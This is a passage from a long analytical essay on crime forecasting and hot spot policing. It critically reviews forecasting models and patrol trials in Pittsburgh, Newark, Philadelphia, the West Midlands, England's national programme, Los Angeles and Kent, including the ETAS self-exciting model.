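| Average excess to expect | 0.19 | 0.24 |

The moving average ranks the busy cell far above the quiet one, with 13 crimes against 2. A network that predicted the excess correctly would rank the quiet cell first. The last row follows from the Poisson distribution. If the expected count is λ and b is below one, the average excess is λ − b(1 − e^(−λ)). When the dispute ends and the quiet cell's risk returns to 0.04 a week, its expected excess falls to about 0.04. The cell then drops down the list, although its two crimes stay in the twelve-month count for most of a year.

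The busy cell's expected excess is 0.19, even though nothing unusual is happening there, because the target sets negative values to zero. If negative values were kept, the cell's good and bad weeks would cancel out and its expected excess would be zero. Only the bad weeks count, and a busy cell has more of them, so chronic cells keep a smaller advantage under the new target. The quiet cell overtakes the busy one only if its risk rises to about 0.20 crimes a week, five times its average for the year.

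Few flare-ups are likely to be that strong, if the Philadelphia robberies are a guide. But half of Pittsburgh's weekly hot spots came from the chronic list, and cells on that list did not also take up temporary places, which left room for cells with milder increases. Some of the temporary cells had probably just had a chance increase in crime.

Using both kinds of hot spot lowered forecasting accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. If that is read as a share of all serious violent crime, it comes to about 22 of the 1,461 crimes in the trial year. The loss is unavoidable with this measure, because each temporary cell replaces a chronic cell with more expected crime. But patrols reached many more parts of the city. Fitzpatrick and colleagues say the temporary forecasts serve equity as well as effectiveness, because a programme based only on chronic hot spots sends police to the same few places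 all year.

The mixed list could still prevent more crime, despite capturing less of it, if a patrol prevented one in ten of the crimes in a chronic cell and one in five in a temporary one.

### Newer models and the simple average

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 report gains from forecasting methods developed since Pittsburgh made its choice. For patrols, the useful test is whether these methods outperform a long moving average when the cells are small enough to patrol and only the top few per cent are flagged.

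The study closest to this, *From Data to Action* (Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana, 2026), compared eight models on monthly crime in Newark, New Jersey, from 2020 to 2023, using cells 1,000 feet on a side. For aggravated assault and homicide, a six-month moving average performed worst. The best model was an explainable boosting machine, which builds a separate curve for the effect of each predictor and adds the curves together. With a tenth of the cells flagged, the moving average captured about 19 per cent of the crimes (an accuracy index of 1.90) and the boosting machine about 39 per cent (3.92).

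This large gap does not overturn the Pittsburgh result. A tenth of Newark's cells covers about two square miles, while Pittsburgh's 36 weekly hot spots covered about a third of a square mile. To pick out 10 per cent of cells, a model has to rank many with little or no recent violence, where a count is weakest. Newark's average also covered half as long a period as Pittsburgh's. The boosting machine used the weather, the businesses in each cell, and census data that Pittsburgh avoided, such as earnings, citizenship and the makeup of households.

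Results from one of the simpler Newark models suggest that the six-month average covered too short a period. The model combined that average with kernel density and a separate baseline for each census tract, and it reached an index of 3.17 without any census data on residents. The density measure had a slightly negative weight, so most of the improvement probably came from the tract baselines, which reflect how violent each area was over the whole training period. This longer history seems to have closed much of the gap, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana split their data 80 to 20 into training and test sets, and unless they split it by date, the baselines could have included crimes from after the months being forecast.

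The moving average predicted vehicle theft much better than assault and homicide. A standard score for such models is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen cell-month with a crime above one without. The moving average scored 0.84 for vehicle theft and 0.64 for assault and homicide, while the best model scored 0.88 and 0.86. Vehicle theft occurred in 23 per cent of cell-months and assault or homicide in 9 per cent, so a six-month count contains far more information about vehicle theft. Frequency cannot be the only reason, because other theft was rarer than assault and the moving average still scored 0.73 for it.

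Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana warn against judging models only by their highest-scoring cells. The accuracy index rises as the flagged area shrinks, and the top cells are the easiest to predict, so a model can look excellent while missing most crime. They wanted to help city agencies and community groups understand where crime occurs, so accuracy across the whole map matters. A patrol commander assigning patrols to 36 cells instead needs to know which model best predicts the highest-scoring cells, even if those are easy to predict.

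Researchers have also used deep learning to forecast crime in fairly small areas. In *Deep Learning for Crime Forecasting*, Albors Zumel, Tizzoni and Campedelli (2025) divided Baltimore, Chicago, Los Angeles and Philadelphia into cells of 0.2 square kilometres, between eight and nine times the size of Pittsburgh's. They forecast whether each cell would have any of five types of crime in the next 12 hours. Their network treats the city like a video in which each 12-hour period is a frame and each cell is a pixel. It predicts the next frame from those of the last 2 or 14 days. Besides past crime, each pixel has 26 census measures and 12 measures of local activity, mostly counts, taken from mobile phone data, of visits to shops, schools and other places.

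The network beat logistic regression, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) and a simpler neural network. With all five crime types combined, it flagged more than 65 per cent of the cells where a crime occurred, while logistic regression and the random forest flagged fewer than 30 per cent. But fewer than one in ten of the network's flags were correct.

In Baltimore, about 2 per cent of cells had a crime in a given 12-hour period. The network caught 65 per cent of those, but fewer than one flag in ten was correct, so it must have flagged at least 13 per cent of all cells. Raising the threshold for a flag did not help much, because the network then missed many more crimes and its precision barely improved. These results are discouraging for patrols, which need a short list of cells.

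About half of the flags were correct if a crime in a neighbouring cell also counted as a hit. Albors Zumel and colleagues defend this rule because an officer can walk to the next cell in five to eight minutes. But the rule makes any forecast look better, since a crime in any of up to nine cells makes a flag correct, and an officer would have to patrol all nine to get the benefit.

Albors Zumel and colleagues did not compare their network with a moving average. They also left out self-exciting models, saying that a fair comparison would require a more advanced version of the network. The network outperformed three other trained models on these data, but the results don't show whether a count of the past year's crimes would have done as well. For violent crime, the network generally did slightly better with 14 days of history than with two, which fits the Pittsburgh finding that a longer history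 helps.

Other recent work is less relevant to choosing which blocks to patrol. *Crime Forecasting* (2025) applied deep learning to daily crime counts in Philadelphia, with the city divided into 42 squares five kilometres on a side. Each square has more than a thousand times the area of a Pittsburgh cell. Forecasts at that scale could help a police force decide how many officers to assign to each district, but not where within the district they should patrol.

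*LLMODE* (2026) describes a forecasting system built around a large language model. It tested the system on New York crime counts summed over a sliding time window, using the previous 96 days to predict the next 48. Neighbouring counts include many of the same crimes, so they change gradually and are easier to predict than separate weekly counts. A 48-day horizon is also too long for a weekly patrol map, and most of the flare-ups that Gorr and Lee found in Pittsburgh would have started and ended within it.

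The journal publisher Inderscience (2026) reports that a new model predicted robberies in several US cities with 86.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 83.2 per cent for its strongest competitor. Such figures can mislead when most cells have no crime. In the Los Angeles data that Albors Zumel and colleagues used, more than 99 per cent of cells had no crime in a given 12 hours, so a forecast of no crime anywhere would have been more than 99 per cent accurate but useless. The new model was also less accurate where crime data were sparse, as they usually are for serious violence in small cells.

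Simple methods are also still in use. For *Predictive Hotspot Mapping for Data-driven Crime Prediction*, Sriram, Sinha and Choudhary (2026) worked with the Delhi police on forecasts for assigning patrol vehicles to street crime. They extended kernel density estimation to cover time as well as space and added a way to include experts' judgement.

### Social conditions as predictors

The Newark and four-city studies both used census data, and British research supports a link between social conditions and crime. The Home Office's *The predictors of police demand* (2026) reviewed 62 UK papers containing 1,114 analyses and identified 49 predictors of crime and other incidents police deal with. Deprivation and inequality in education and income were associated with more burglary, robbery and theft. Higher unemployment was associated with more violent crime, and population changes were generally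 associated with more crime.

The review rated a predictor as having good evidence if it had seven or more analyses, and 18 of the 49 predictors met this standard. The rating therefore reflects how often researchers have studied a predictor, not how strongly it is related to crime. The Home Office also stresses that these associations do not establish causes.

A predictor can be associated with crime without improving next week's map. Unemployment may help explain why one district has more violence than another, but it changes slowly, and a cell's crime count over the past year already reflects much of its effect. Census figures are more useful in the many cells with no recent violence, where the count provides little information. They help less with temporary hot spots than with chronic ones, because the American census estimates in the Newark and four-city studies change at most once a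 year and cannot reflect a dispute that began on a particular block last week.

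## Patrols at fixed hot spots in Minneapolis, Philadelphia and the West Midlands

In the first large trials of hot spot policing, police and researchers picked the hot spots once, from past crime, rather than forecasting them each week. Police then patrolled the same places until the trial ended. Hot spots picked this way are mostly chronic, so these trials mainly test whether extra patrol reduces crime at chronic hot spots.

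### Minneapolis

In the 1980s many criminologists doubted that police patrol measurably affected crime. A patrol-car experiment in Kansas City in the 1970s had found no significant effect. Sherman and Weisburd (1995), in *General Deterrent Effects of Police Patrol in Crime "Hot Spots"*, tested patrol in much smaller places, at 110 hot spots in Minneapolis. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Evidence-Based Policing Matrix* describes these as small clusters of addresses with frequent crime calls. For a year, police gave extra patrol to 55 of them, and observers spent 7,542 hours at the hot spots, or almost 70 hours at each.

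The observers saw police about twice as often at the treated hot spots as at the controls, though the ratio varied widely with the seasons. Sherman and Weisburd found that total crime calls fell by 6 to 13 per cent, while observers saw half as much disorder at the treated hot spots as at the controls. The results may differ because disorder on a street corner can stop as soon as officers arrive, whereas many crime calls come from inside buildings, where a patrol has little influence.

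The size of the fall in calls is less certain than its direction. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of programme evaluations, the data for October and early November 1989 contained errors. Sherman and Weisburd analysed four periods and judged the one ending on 31 July the most suitable. A choice of several periods makes a favourable result easier to find, even when the researchers have a good reason for the one they choose.

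The extra patrol in Minneapolis was intermittent, and Koper later used the observers' records to estimate how long each stop should last. Police in Philadelphia patrolled much more intensively.

### Foot patrol in Philadelphia

An earlier experiment in Newark, New Jersey, had varied foot patrol across 12 beats. Residents of the patrolled beats became less afraid of crime, but recorded crime did not change significantly. Some beats were commercial streets up to 16 blocks long, so an officer who left a corner would not be back soon. *The Philadelphia Foot Patrol Experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2011) used shorter beats and placed them where violence was worst.

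The researchers took outdoor violent crimes from 2006 to 2008, gave the older years less weight, and assigned each crime to the nearest of Philadelphia's nearly 22,000 street intersections. The worst 220 intersections, about 1 per cent of the total, had 15 per cent of the robberies in 2008. Police commanders drew beats that each contained at least one of these intersections, and the researchers narrowed them down to 120. They ranked the beats by past violence, paired beats that were next to each other in the ranking, and randomly chose one in each pair for foot patrol, leaving the other as a control. The commanders asked for one control beat to be patrolled, and the researchers swapped it with a patrolled beat that had a similar level of violence.

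Two pairs of officers fresh from the police academy covered each of the 60 patrolled beats in summer 2009. Between them, the pairs were scheduled to work from 10 a.m. to 2 a.m., Tuesday to Saturday, giving each beat 80 hours of patrol a week. That was close to saturation, since the average beat had 1.3 miles of street, which takes about half an hour to walk. The researchers had no money to measure how much of the scheduled time officers spent in their beats. Students who accompanied the patrols reported that several officers strayed beyond their boundaries, out of boredom or because they thought crime was moving to nearby streets.

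Violent crime in the patrolled beats fell from 359 offences in the three months before the patrols to 306 in the first three months with them. In the control beats it rose from 296 to 327. Ratcliffe and colleagues assumed that the patrolled beats would otherwise have had the same proportional rise as the controls:

359 × (327 / 296) − 306 = 90.6

The trial's best-known result is a 23 per cent reduction in violence, or about 90 crimes prevented. That estimate depends heavily on the three months before the patrols, when the patrolled beats had 63 more violent crimes than the control beats. Over the previous three years the two groups had been almost identical, so most of that gap was probably due to chance and would have closed without any patrols.

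Ratcliffe and colleagues recognised this problem and also ran a regression that adjusts for each beat's earlier count. In that model, a beat with one more violent crime before the patrols had, on average, only 0.45 more during them. The estimated effect of patrol depends on how much of the initial gap the calculation expects to persist:

| How the calculation treats the earlier gap | Violent crimes prevented | Reduction |
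|---|---|---|
| Ignores it and compares only the months with patrols | 21 | 6% |
| Expects a little under half of it to persist (regression) | 49 | 14% |
| Expects all of it to persist and grow with the control beats | 91 | 23% |

The regression is the most defensible of the three. Its estimated effect was 0.82 fewer violent crimes per beat, which was not statistically significant (95 per cent confidence interval from about 2.0 fewer to 0.4 more).

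When a further regression let the effect vary with a beat's earlier violence, the patrols did make a significant difference. Patrolled beats that had eight violent crimes in the three months before went on to have about 2.3 fewer than comparable control beats, and those that had 11 went on to have four fewer. Beats with fewer than about six showed no benefit. Ratcliffe and colleagues concluded that foot patrol works only above a threshold of violence, which is plausible because there is more to prevent there. But they looked for this pattern after an exploratory analysis had suggested it, so it needs confirmation in another trial.

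Some of the violence may have moved to the streets around the patrolled beats, where crime rose from 320 offences to 391, about 37 more than the trend in the control beats would predict. Ratcliffe and colleagues subtracted these 37 from their estimate of 90 crimes prevented, leaving a net 53. Subtracting them from the regression estimate of 49 would leave about 12. However, the researchers did not measure the streets around the control beats, and they caution that their method may overstate displacement.

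The trial also can't separate the effect of officers being visible from the effect of what they did. Police stops of pedestrians rose by 64 per cent in the patrolled beats and hardly changed in the control beats. In the most violent fifth of the beats, foot patrol officers made an average of 115 pedestrian stops per beat, about twice as many as in the least violent fifth. Violence also fell most in those beats, so either more presence or more stops could explain the threshold.

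Officers patrolled 24 of the beats for 22 weeks and the other 36 for 12 weeks. In a follow-up of the experiment, Sorg, Haberman and colleagues found that deterrence in the 22-week beats weakened while the patrols were still running. Discussing the long-established beats in Newark, Ratcliffe and colleagues had suggested that this might happen because officers get tired of the assignment or because offenders learn the patrols' routine. Either would be a particular problem with a fixed list of hot spots, because the same officers return to the same corners all season.

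A later Philadelphia trial, *Does What Police Do at Hot Spots Matter?*, compared three tactics at 81 violent places: foot patrol, problem-oriented policing (in which officers try to fix the underlying causes of crime at a place) and offender-focused policing (which concentrates on known repeat offenders). Each tactic had 27 places, 20 treated and seven controls. Only offender-focused policing clearly reduced violence, by 42 per cent for all violent crime and 50 per cent for violent felonies.

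With seven control places per tactic, the trial could detect only large effects, so it could have missed a smaller benefit from foot patrol. Before randomising, the researchers chose places that seemed suited to each tactic, so differences in the tactics' results may partly reflect differences between the places.

### Two English pilots

English police have recently run several trials of much less patrolling, usually one short foot patrol a day. Most are crossover trials in which a random draw decides each day which hot spots get a patrol. The strongest result came from Southend-on-Sea, a seaside town east of London. In *Effects of One-a-Day Foot Patrols on Hot Spots of Serious Violence*, Basford, Sims and colleagues (2021) mapped a year of serious assaults, robberies and drug dealing there and selected 20 squares about 150 metres on a side. On each of 90 days in the summer and autumn of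 2020, pairs of officers were due to patrol eight of the squares on foot, spending 15 to 20 minutes in each square.

The officers made 708 of the 720 planned visits. They worked on protected overtime, and the control room could redeploy them only for an immediate threat to life. Six crimes of the targeted kinds occurred on patrol days and 34 on control days, but there were more control days. At the control rate, patrol days would have had 23 such crimes, so six was a reduction of 74 per cent.

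The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If patrols had made no difference, about 16 of the 40 crimes would have fallen on patrol days, and the probability of six or fewer would be below one in a thousand. The size of the effect is much less certain, because a few more crimes on patrol days would have changed it considerably. Across all crimes visible from the street, which were more numerous, the reduction was 31 per cent.

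The second pilot, in Bedfordshire, used far larger areas. Bland, Leggetter and colleagues (2021), in *Fifteen Minutes per Day Keeps the Violence Away*, chose 21 census areas with persistently high youth violence and directed patrols to the worst streets in each. Every day for 90 days, they assigned seven areas to a 15-minute foot patrol. Officers delivered the full 15 minutes on 57 per cent of the assigned days, but Bland and colleagues analysed every day as assigned, whether or not officers completed the patrol (an intention-to-treat analysis).

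There were about a quarter fewer violent crimes and robberies on patrol days, with an average of 0.11 per area compared with 0.15 on control days. The main result was a 44 per cent drop in harm, measured with the Cambridge Crime Harm Index. The index weights each crime by the number of days in prison that English sentencing guidelines recommend as a starting point for a first offender. A serious wounding can count as much as eight ordinary assaults, so totals over a short trial depend on a few serious crimes.

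The evidence for an effect on violence in Bedfordshire is also weaker than the published significance tests suggest. At least one violent crime occurred on 9.5 per cent of patrol days and 11.0 per cent of control days, and Bland and colleagues report a p-value of 0.02 for this difference. A standard test of two proportions gives about 0.3, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about three times in ten. The difference in the number of crimes is more convincing, but not overwhelming. The trial took place under Covid restrictions, when pubs and shops were closed for long periods.

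Bland and colleagues found no sign that deterrence lasted into the days after a patrol. Violence was lower on the second and third consecutive days of patrol than on the first, although few areas had long runs of patrols. In a 100-metre ring around each area, all the crime measures were slightly higher on patrol days, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

### The West Midlands trial

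The pilots encouraged the Home Office, the British interior ministry, to pay for hot spot patrols in the 20 police forces with the most serious violence. One was West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham and its neighbours. The force evaluated its patrols itself in *Violent Crime Hotspot Policing RCT* (2023).

Analysts mapped violence that caused injury between January 2019 and September 2022, leaving out domestic abuse and assaults on emergency workers. They used kernel density estimation on a grid of 10-metre squares and looked for places that stayed hot from month to month. They dropped places that were dangerous only at night, because the neighbourhood officers who would do the patrols rarely worked then. They also dropped clusters at a single pub, hospital or police station, and places that already had a policing plan. Local officers then helped draw boundaries that made sensible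 walking routes. The final 57 hot spots covered 1.4 per cent of the force's area and had 16.9 per cent of the violence with injury.

The trial assigned each hot spot an extra foot patrol, between 11 a.m. and 9 p.m., on a random half of days from October 2022 to April 2023. Officers completed 4,425 patrols, 74 per cent of those planned. They missed the rest mostly because of major incidents, bank holidays and a lack of volunteers for overtime. Patrols were meant to last about 20 to 50 minutes, but the location data were too sparse to confirm how long officers stayed. Signals from neighbourhood officers' radios were only 29 per cent more frequent in the hot spots on days with an extra patrol, so the contrast between patrol and control days was modest.

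The force estimated that an extra patrol reduced violence with injury by 6.3 per cent on the same day, with an 86.6 per cent probability that the true effect was a reduction. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 16 per cent less violence to 5 per cent more. Over seven months, the estimate would mean 42 crimes prevented out of about 1,820.

This effect is much smaller than Southend's 74 per cent, but the gap in crimes prevented per visit is narrower. Patrols in Southend prevented about one targeted crime for every 42 visits, and those in the West Midlands about one for every 105. The West Midlands hot spots were larger and had more violence per day, so preventing a single crime changed the percentage less.

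The analysis probably makes the patrols look better than they were, because the force compared days on which a patrol took place with all other days. This moved about 1,560 missed patrols into the control group. Officers missed some of them because of major incidents, and such days may well be more violent than usual. An intention-to-treat analysis would have kept the missed patrols in the patrol group. The model adjusts for the day of the week and for New Year, when both violence and staffing are unusual, but it can't adjust for every busy day.

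West Midlands Police also used a second model to look for effects that lasted beyond the day of the patrol. It compared each day with those at least five days after the last patrol. Violence was 12 per cent lower on the day of a patrol, then 2, 14 and 20 per cent lower on the next three days, and 9 per cent higher on the fourth day after the patrol. Adding up these effects raised the estimate to 150 crimes prevented. The force took this as strong evidence that deterrence lasts about three days.

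The pattern is odd, because deterrence should fade steadily instead of peaking on the third day. The comparison days are also a poor baseline. If patrols had taken place on a random half of days, a hot spot would have gone five days without one about 3 per cent of the time, which would give roughly 370 such days in the trial, but there were 1,780. Most therefore came from missed patrols, so the comparison was largely between well-staffed and poorly staffed periods.

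An advisory committee that reviewed the evaluation questioned its statistical significance, its crossover design and its narrow test for displacement. West Midlands Police had checked only a 50-metre ring around each hot spot, where it found no change. The force replied in *Violent Crime Hotspot RCT Project Update* (2023) that it needed to know whether patrols were probably worth their cost, which does not require a result to pass a fixed threshold of significance. That is a reasonable way to decide, provided the estimate is unbiased. The force had no resources for a second trial and recommended telling readers that "further research is required".

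### The national programme

The Home Office pooled results from the forces it funded, giving a far larger sample than any single trial. In the year to March 2022, violence and robbery in the hot spots were 7 per cent lower on patrol days than on other days. The Home Office's *Hot spot policing in England and Wales, year ending March 2023* (2025) found no reduction the following year. Across 18 forces, violence and robbery were on average 0.9 per cent higher on patrol days, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.6 per cent lower to 3.5 per cent higher. No force had a statistically significant reduction, even though the programme had paid for more than 90,000 patrols.

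Ten of the 18 forces randomised at least part of their patrol schedule, but the actual visits were often less random than the plan. Where officers choose the days, they may go when they expect trouble, which makes patrols look less effective. The Home Office adjusted for seasons, days of the week and each area's usual crime, but it counted the whole day as patrolled even if officers arrived at 11 p.m. The choice of days and the whole-day counting could both hide a small effect. Both problems were presumably there in the first year too, so they don't easily explain why the 7 per cent reduction disappeared.

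The Home Office thinks waning or uneven implementation is the most likely reason. Forces made about 29,000 fewer patrols than in the previous year and spent 15 per cent of the money on problem-solving work, which the evaluation did not test. Alternatively, offenders may have got used to the patrols, as the decay in Philadelphia would suggest.

The Home Office also considers the more favourable possibility that regular patrols had reduced crime on all days, leaving no difference between patrol days and other days. Comparing patrolled areas with unpatrolled ones would reveal such an effect. One force made this comparison using matched control areas and estimated 7 per cent more violence in the patrolled areas, with an interval from 3 per cent less to 17 per cent more. This does not support the favourable explanation, but a single force's result is too imprecise to rule it out.

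Patrols did seem to help police solve crimes. Police solved 8.1 per cent more violence and robbery offences on patrol days. This may be worthwhile in itself, but it is a different benefit from preventing violence.

Two trials in Thames Valley, a large and mostly non-metropolitan force west of London, had similarly weak results. Both used a phone app to send officers to hot spots between 2021 and 2024. The first sent specialist officers to small hexagons, each about the size of seven football pitches. They spent much more time in the hot spots, and violent crime was 8.74 per cent lower, according to *Testing application-based tasking and hotspots policing* (2025), a summary by the German crime prevention congress Deutscher Präventionstag. The difference in crime was not statistically significant.

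The second trial, which used larger areas and local officers, also found no significant reduction. Thames Valley Violence Prevention Partnership's *What Works* suggests that local officers may have been patrolling those areas regardless of the app's instructions. If so, the control areas were getting much of the treatment.

### The pooled evidence

Combining many trials makes it easier to detect effects that are too small for one trial to establish. The main synthesis is the 2019 review by Braga and colleagues for the Campbell Collaboration, an international network that publishes systematic reviews. Its 65 studies contain 78 separate tests. It reports results as standardised effect sizes, which divide the difference between the treated and control groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how much crime varies from place to place:

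d = (control mean − treated mean) / standard deviation

The Home Office quotes the review's average effect sizes as 0.102 for violent crime, 0.124 for property crime, 0.161 for disorder and 0.244 for drug offences. All four are statistically significant but small by the usual conventions. In the Philadelphia foot patrol trial, control beats averaged 5.45 violent crimes in three months, with a standard deviation of 4.26, so an effect of 0.102 would mean about 0.43 fewer crimes per beat, or 8 per cent.

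That is smaller than both the trial's 23 per cent headline figure and the 14 per cent from its more careful regression. It is close to the estimates from the West Midlands, the first Thames Valley trial and the first year of the national programme. Most of the individual trials could not distinguish a reduction of that size from zero. When planning their trial, the West Midlands analysts calculated that three months of data would reliably produce a significant result only if patrols cut violence by about 20 per cent.

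The review's average includes problem-oriented policing, which reduced crime more than extra patrols did, so the average for patrols alone is probably lower. It also includes non-randomised studies, which found larger effects, probably in part because of regression to the mean.

The review found diffusion of benefits more often than displacement, which is more reassuring than the Philadelphia trial's result. In the forces with usable data for the year to March 2022, violence and robbery fell by 11 per cent in the hot spots on patrol days. The Home Office tested for displacement and diffusion in a 50-metre ring around these hot spots and found neither. This is a weak test, because offenders can easily walk farther than that.

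Most of the evidence comes from the United States. West Midlands Police report that a review by the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, covered 73 studies, 51 of them American and only two British. Violence is usually much rarer in British hot spots than in American ones, which leaves less to prevent and makes any effect harder to detect.

A later summary by the Youth Endowment Fund, a British charity that funds research on youth violence, gave a higher estimate in 2022, that hot spot policing reduces violent crime by 14 per cent on average. Jacques (2022), in *Targeted policing in high-crime areas reduces youth violence, research finds*, reports this estimate and mentions a recent trial in which violence fell by as much as 74 per cent, which matches the result in Southend. The estimate came out before the results of the national programme's second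 year were known. Small pilots with striking results often attract funding for wider programmes, which then tend to show smaller effects, partly because chance inflated the pilots' results. A reduction in violence of 5 to 10 per cent is more realistic for short daily patrols, and it may be smaller where officers patrol the same places for years.

### Effects across a whole city

Even a successful programme will have a limited effect on total crime, because fixed hot spots contain only a minority of it. In 19 of the funded English and Welsh forces, the hot spots covered about 0.5 per cent of the land and contained 10.6 per cent of the violence and robbery. The Home Office calculates that patrols would have to cut crime in the hot spots by 47 per cent to reduce the total by 5 per cent. If the 7 per cent reduction in the programme's first year applied every day, it would lower the total by about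 0.7 per cent.

The West Midlands result implies an even smaller change. Before the trial, the force recorded an average of 62.9 crimes of violence with injury a day, or about 13,200 over a period as long as the trial. The 42 crimes that patrols may have prevented are 0.3 per cent of that number. Yearly crime totals vary by much more for other reasons, so comparing citywide figures before and after a programme would probably not show whether it had worked.

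Police could cover more hot spots, but each additional one would be quieter than the last. The West Midlands analysts put the cost of a patrol at £124 and the social cost of a violent crime with injury at £16,900, so a patrol pays for itself if it prevents 0.0073 crimes. At a 6.3 per cent reduction, a patrol breaks even in a hot spot with about 0.12 such crimes a day, or one every eight or nine days. The median hot spot in the trial had 0.13 a day. If the effect lasts only for the day of the patrol, about half of the existing hot spots were barely worth patrolling or not worth it, and there would be little reason to add quieter ones.

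## Daily forecasts against crime analysts in Los Angeles and Kent

The trials at fixed hot spots compared extra patrols with ordinary policing. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) instead compared two ways of choosing where to patrol. In three Los Angeles police divisions, officers patrolled every day, following an algorithm's map on some days and a crime analyst's on others. The paper also compared the two kinds of forecast in Kent, a county in south-east England, without sending patrols. The algorithm correctly predicted more crimes than the analysts did in both places, but the evidence that patrols prevented more crime by following it is much weaker.

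### The ETAS model

The algorithm was the self-exciting model ETAS, short for epidemic-type aftershock sequence. It gives each grid cell, 150 metres on a side, a crime rate that changes over time. For cell n at time t, the rate is

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The first term, μₙ, is the cell's constant background rate. The sum covers the cell's past crimes, and tᵢ is the time of crime i. Each crime initially raises the rate by θω, and the increase fades at a speed that depends on ω.

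Suppose a cell has a background rate of 0.01 crimes a day, or about four a year, with θ at 0.2 and ω at 0.1 a day. After a single crime, the rate changes as follows:

| Time since the crime | Background rate | Added by the crime | Total rate per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.028 |
| 1 week | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 2 weeks | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 30 days | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.011 |

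A crime yesterday nearly triples the cell's rate, but the increase has almost gone after a month. The increase adds up to θ over all future days. Here θ is 0.2, so each crime directly triggers 0.2 more on average. Those crimes can trigger others, which brings the total to 0.25 for each initial crime. Every such chain eventually dies out as long as θ is below one.

The two terms put chronic and short-lived risk on the same scale. For example, a chronic cell with no recent crime might have a background rate of 0.03 a day, and a quiet cell a background rate of 0.003. One crime in the quiet cell yesterday raises its rate to 0.021, which is still below the chronic cell's. If there was another crime the day before, the quiet cell's rate is 0.037, which is above the chronic cell's. Without further crime, it drops below the chronic cell's again within three days.

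Crime reports do not record whether an earlier crime triggered a later one, so the model estimates this from the timing of the crimes. It uses expectation-maximisation, which starts with guesses for μ, θ and ω and then repeats two steps.

The expectation step divides each crime between its possible sources, in proportion to how much each contributed to the rate at that moment. The probability that crime j came from the background is μₙ / λₙ(tⱼ), and the probability that crime i triggered it is θω e^(−ω(tⱼ − tᵢ)) / λₙ(tⱼ). In the first example, a second crime one day after the first has a 36 per cent probability of being a background crime (0.010 / 0.028) and a 64 per cent probability of being triggered. If the second crime comes 30 days after the first, the probabilities are 91 and 9 per cent.

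The maximisation step treats these probabilities as fractions of a crime and uses them to update the three quantities. A cell's new μ is the sum of its background fractions divided by the number of days in the data. The new θ is the sum of all the triggered fractions divided by the total number of crimes. The new ω is one divided by the average gap between an earlier crime and a later one, with each gap weighted by the probability that the earlier crime triggered the later one. The two steps alternate until the estimates settle.

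Because the model's background rate is constant, other changes can look like triggering. If burglaries in a cell rise for a month because many residents are away, the model can only fit the cluster by treating the later burglaries as triggered by the first ones. This has little effect on next week's forecast, since the risk is high either way, but it makes θ an unreliable measure of how contagious crime is.

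This version of the model also ignores neighbouring cells, although armed robberies in Philadelphia raised the risk up to three blocks away.

### How the trial worked

Every morning the software re-estimated the model from the previous 365 days of crime and ranked the cells. The top 20 became boxes on a map. Independently, a crime analyst chose 20 boxes of the same size. Officers used one of the two maps, chosen at random, for the next 24 hours. North Hollywood and Southwest divisions had a new set of boxes for each 12-hour shift, while Foothill had one set a day.

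The trial lasted from November 2011 to January 2013 and ran for five to eight months in each division. After dropping days when the analyst was absent, Mohler and colleagues had 510 days, 249 with the algorithm's map and 261 with the analyst's. Officers, supervisors and commanders did not know that there were two kinds of map. Officers were told to "get in the box" whenever they had time and to use their own judgement once there.

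Randomising days allowed a controlled comparison even though the list of hot spots changed every day. The usual method, assigning half of the hot spots to patrol, needs a fixed set of places as the control group. Comparing days also meant that the same officers worked in the same neighbourhoods under both conditions. The researchers could measure crime across each whole division, so crime that moved a few streets would not count as prevented. They ruled out days with no police at all on practical and ethical grounds.

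The target crimes in Los Angeles were burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which made up 55 per cent of reported crime. The patrol results therefore provide no direct evidence about violence. Property crime also suits a daily forecast better than serious violence because it is more common. Each division had between five and nine target crimes a day, while the whole of Pittsburgh had about four serious violent crimes a day.

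In Kent, the researchers compared forecasts for the Maidstone and Sevenoaks divisions on 58 days in early 2013. They say the target crimes there included robbery and violence against the person, but the note to their results lists only burglary, vehicle crime and criminal damage. So it is unclear whether even the forecasting test covered violence.

The Los Angeles analysts spent up to two hours a day on maps of the past week's crime and put boxes on small recent clusters. The Kent analyst spent three to four hours, mostly on where known repeat offenders lived, worked and met associates, and gave much more weight to a burglary near one of those places than to one with no known link to an offender.

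### Forecast accuracy

To measure accuracy, the researchers counted crimes inside boxes that officers were not using, because patrols might prevent the very crimes that a map had correctly predicted. In Kent no officers used the maps. In Southwest, the researchers scored the algorithm on the analyst's days and the analyst on the algorithm's days. They also scored two simple maps that ranked cells by their crimes over the past three or seven days. The figures below are the percentage of target crimes inside the boxes:

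| Division | 3-day count | 7-day count | Analyst | ETAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 2.9 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 9.8 |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 6.8 |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 1.8 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 4.7 |

ETAS captured between 1.4 and 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts. The counts are small, with 46 crimes against 20 in Southwest and 60 against 42 in Maidstone. Mohler and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can only detect an advantage for the algorithm. Two-sided tests on the same counts give p-values of about 0.06 in Maidstone, 0.04 in Sevenoaks and 0.002 in Southwest. The algorithm's advantage is convincing because it appeared in all three divisions.

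Most of the boxes ETAS flagged still had no target crimes. Over the 117 days of the Southwest test, it flagged 4,680 boxes, counting each shift separately, and 46 target crimes occurred in them, or about one for every hundred boxes.

The prediction accuracy index was 85 in Maidstone and 3.5 in Southwest, partly because Maidstone division is so large. It covers 393 square kilometres, so the boxes took up only 0.11 per cent of it, compared with 1.3 per cent of Southwest. A map that merely avoided large areas with little crime would have a high index in Maidstone.

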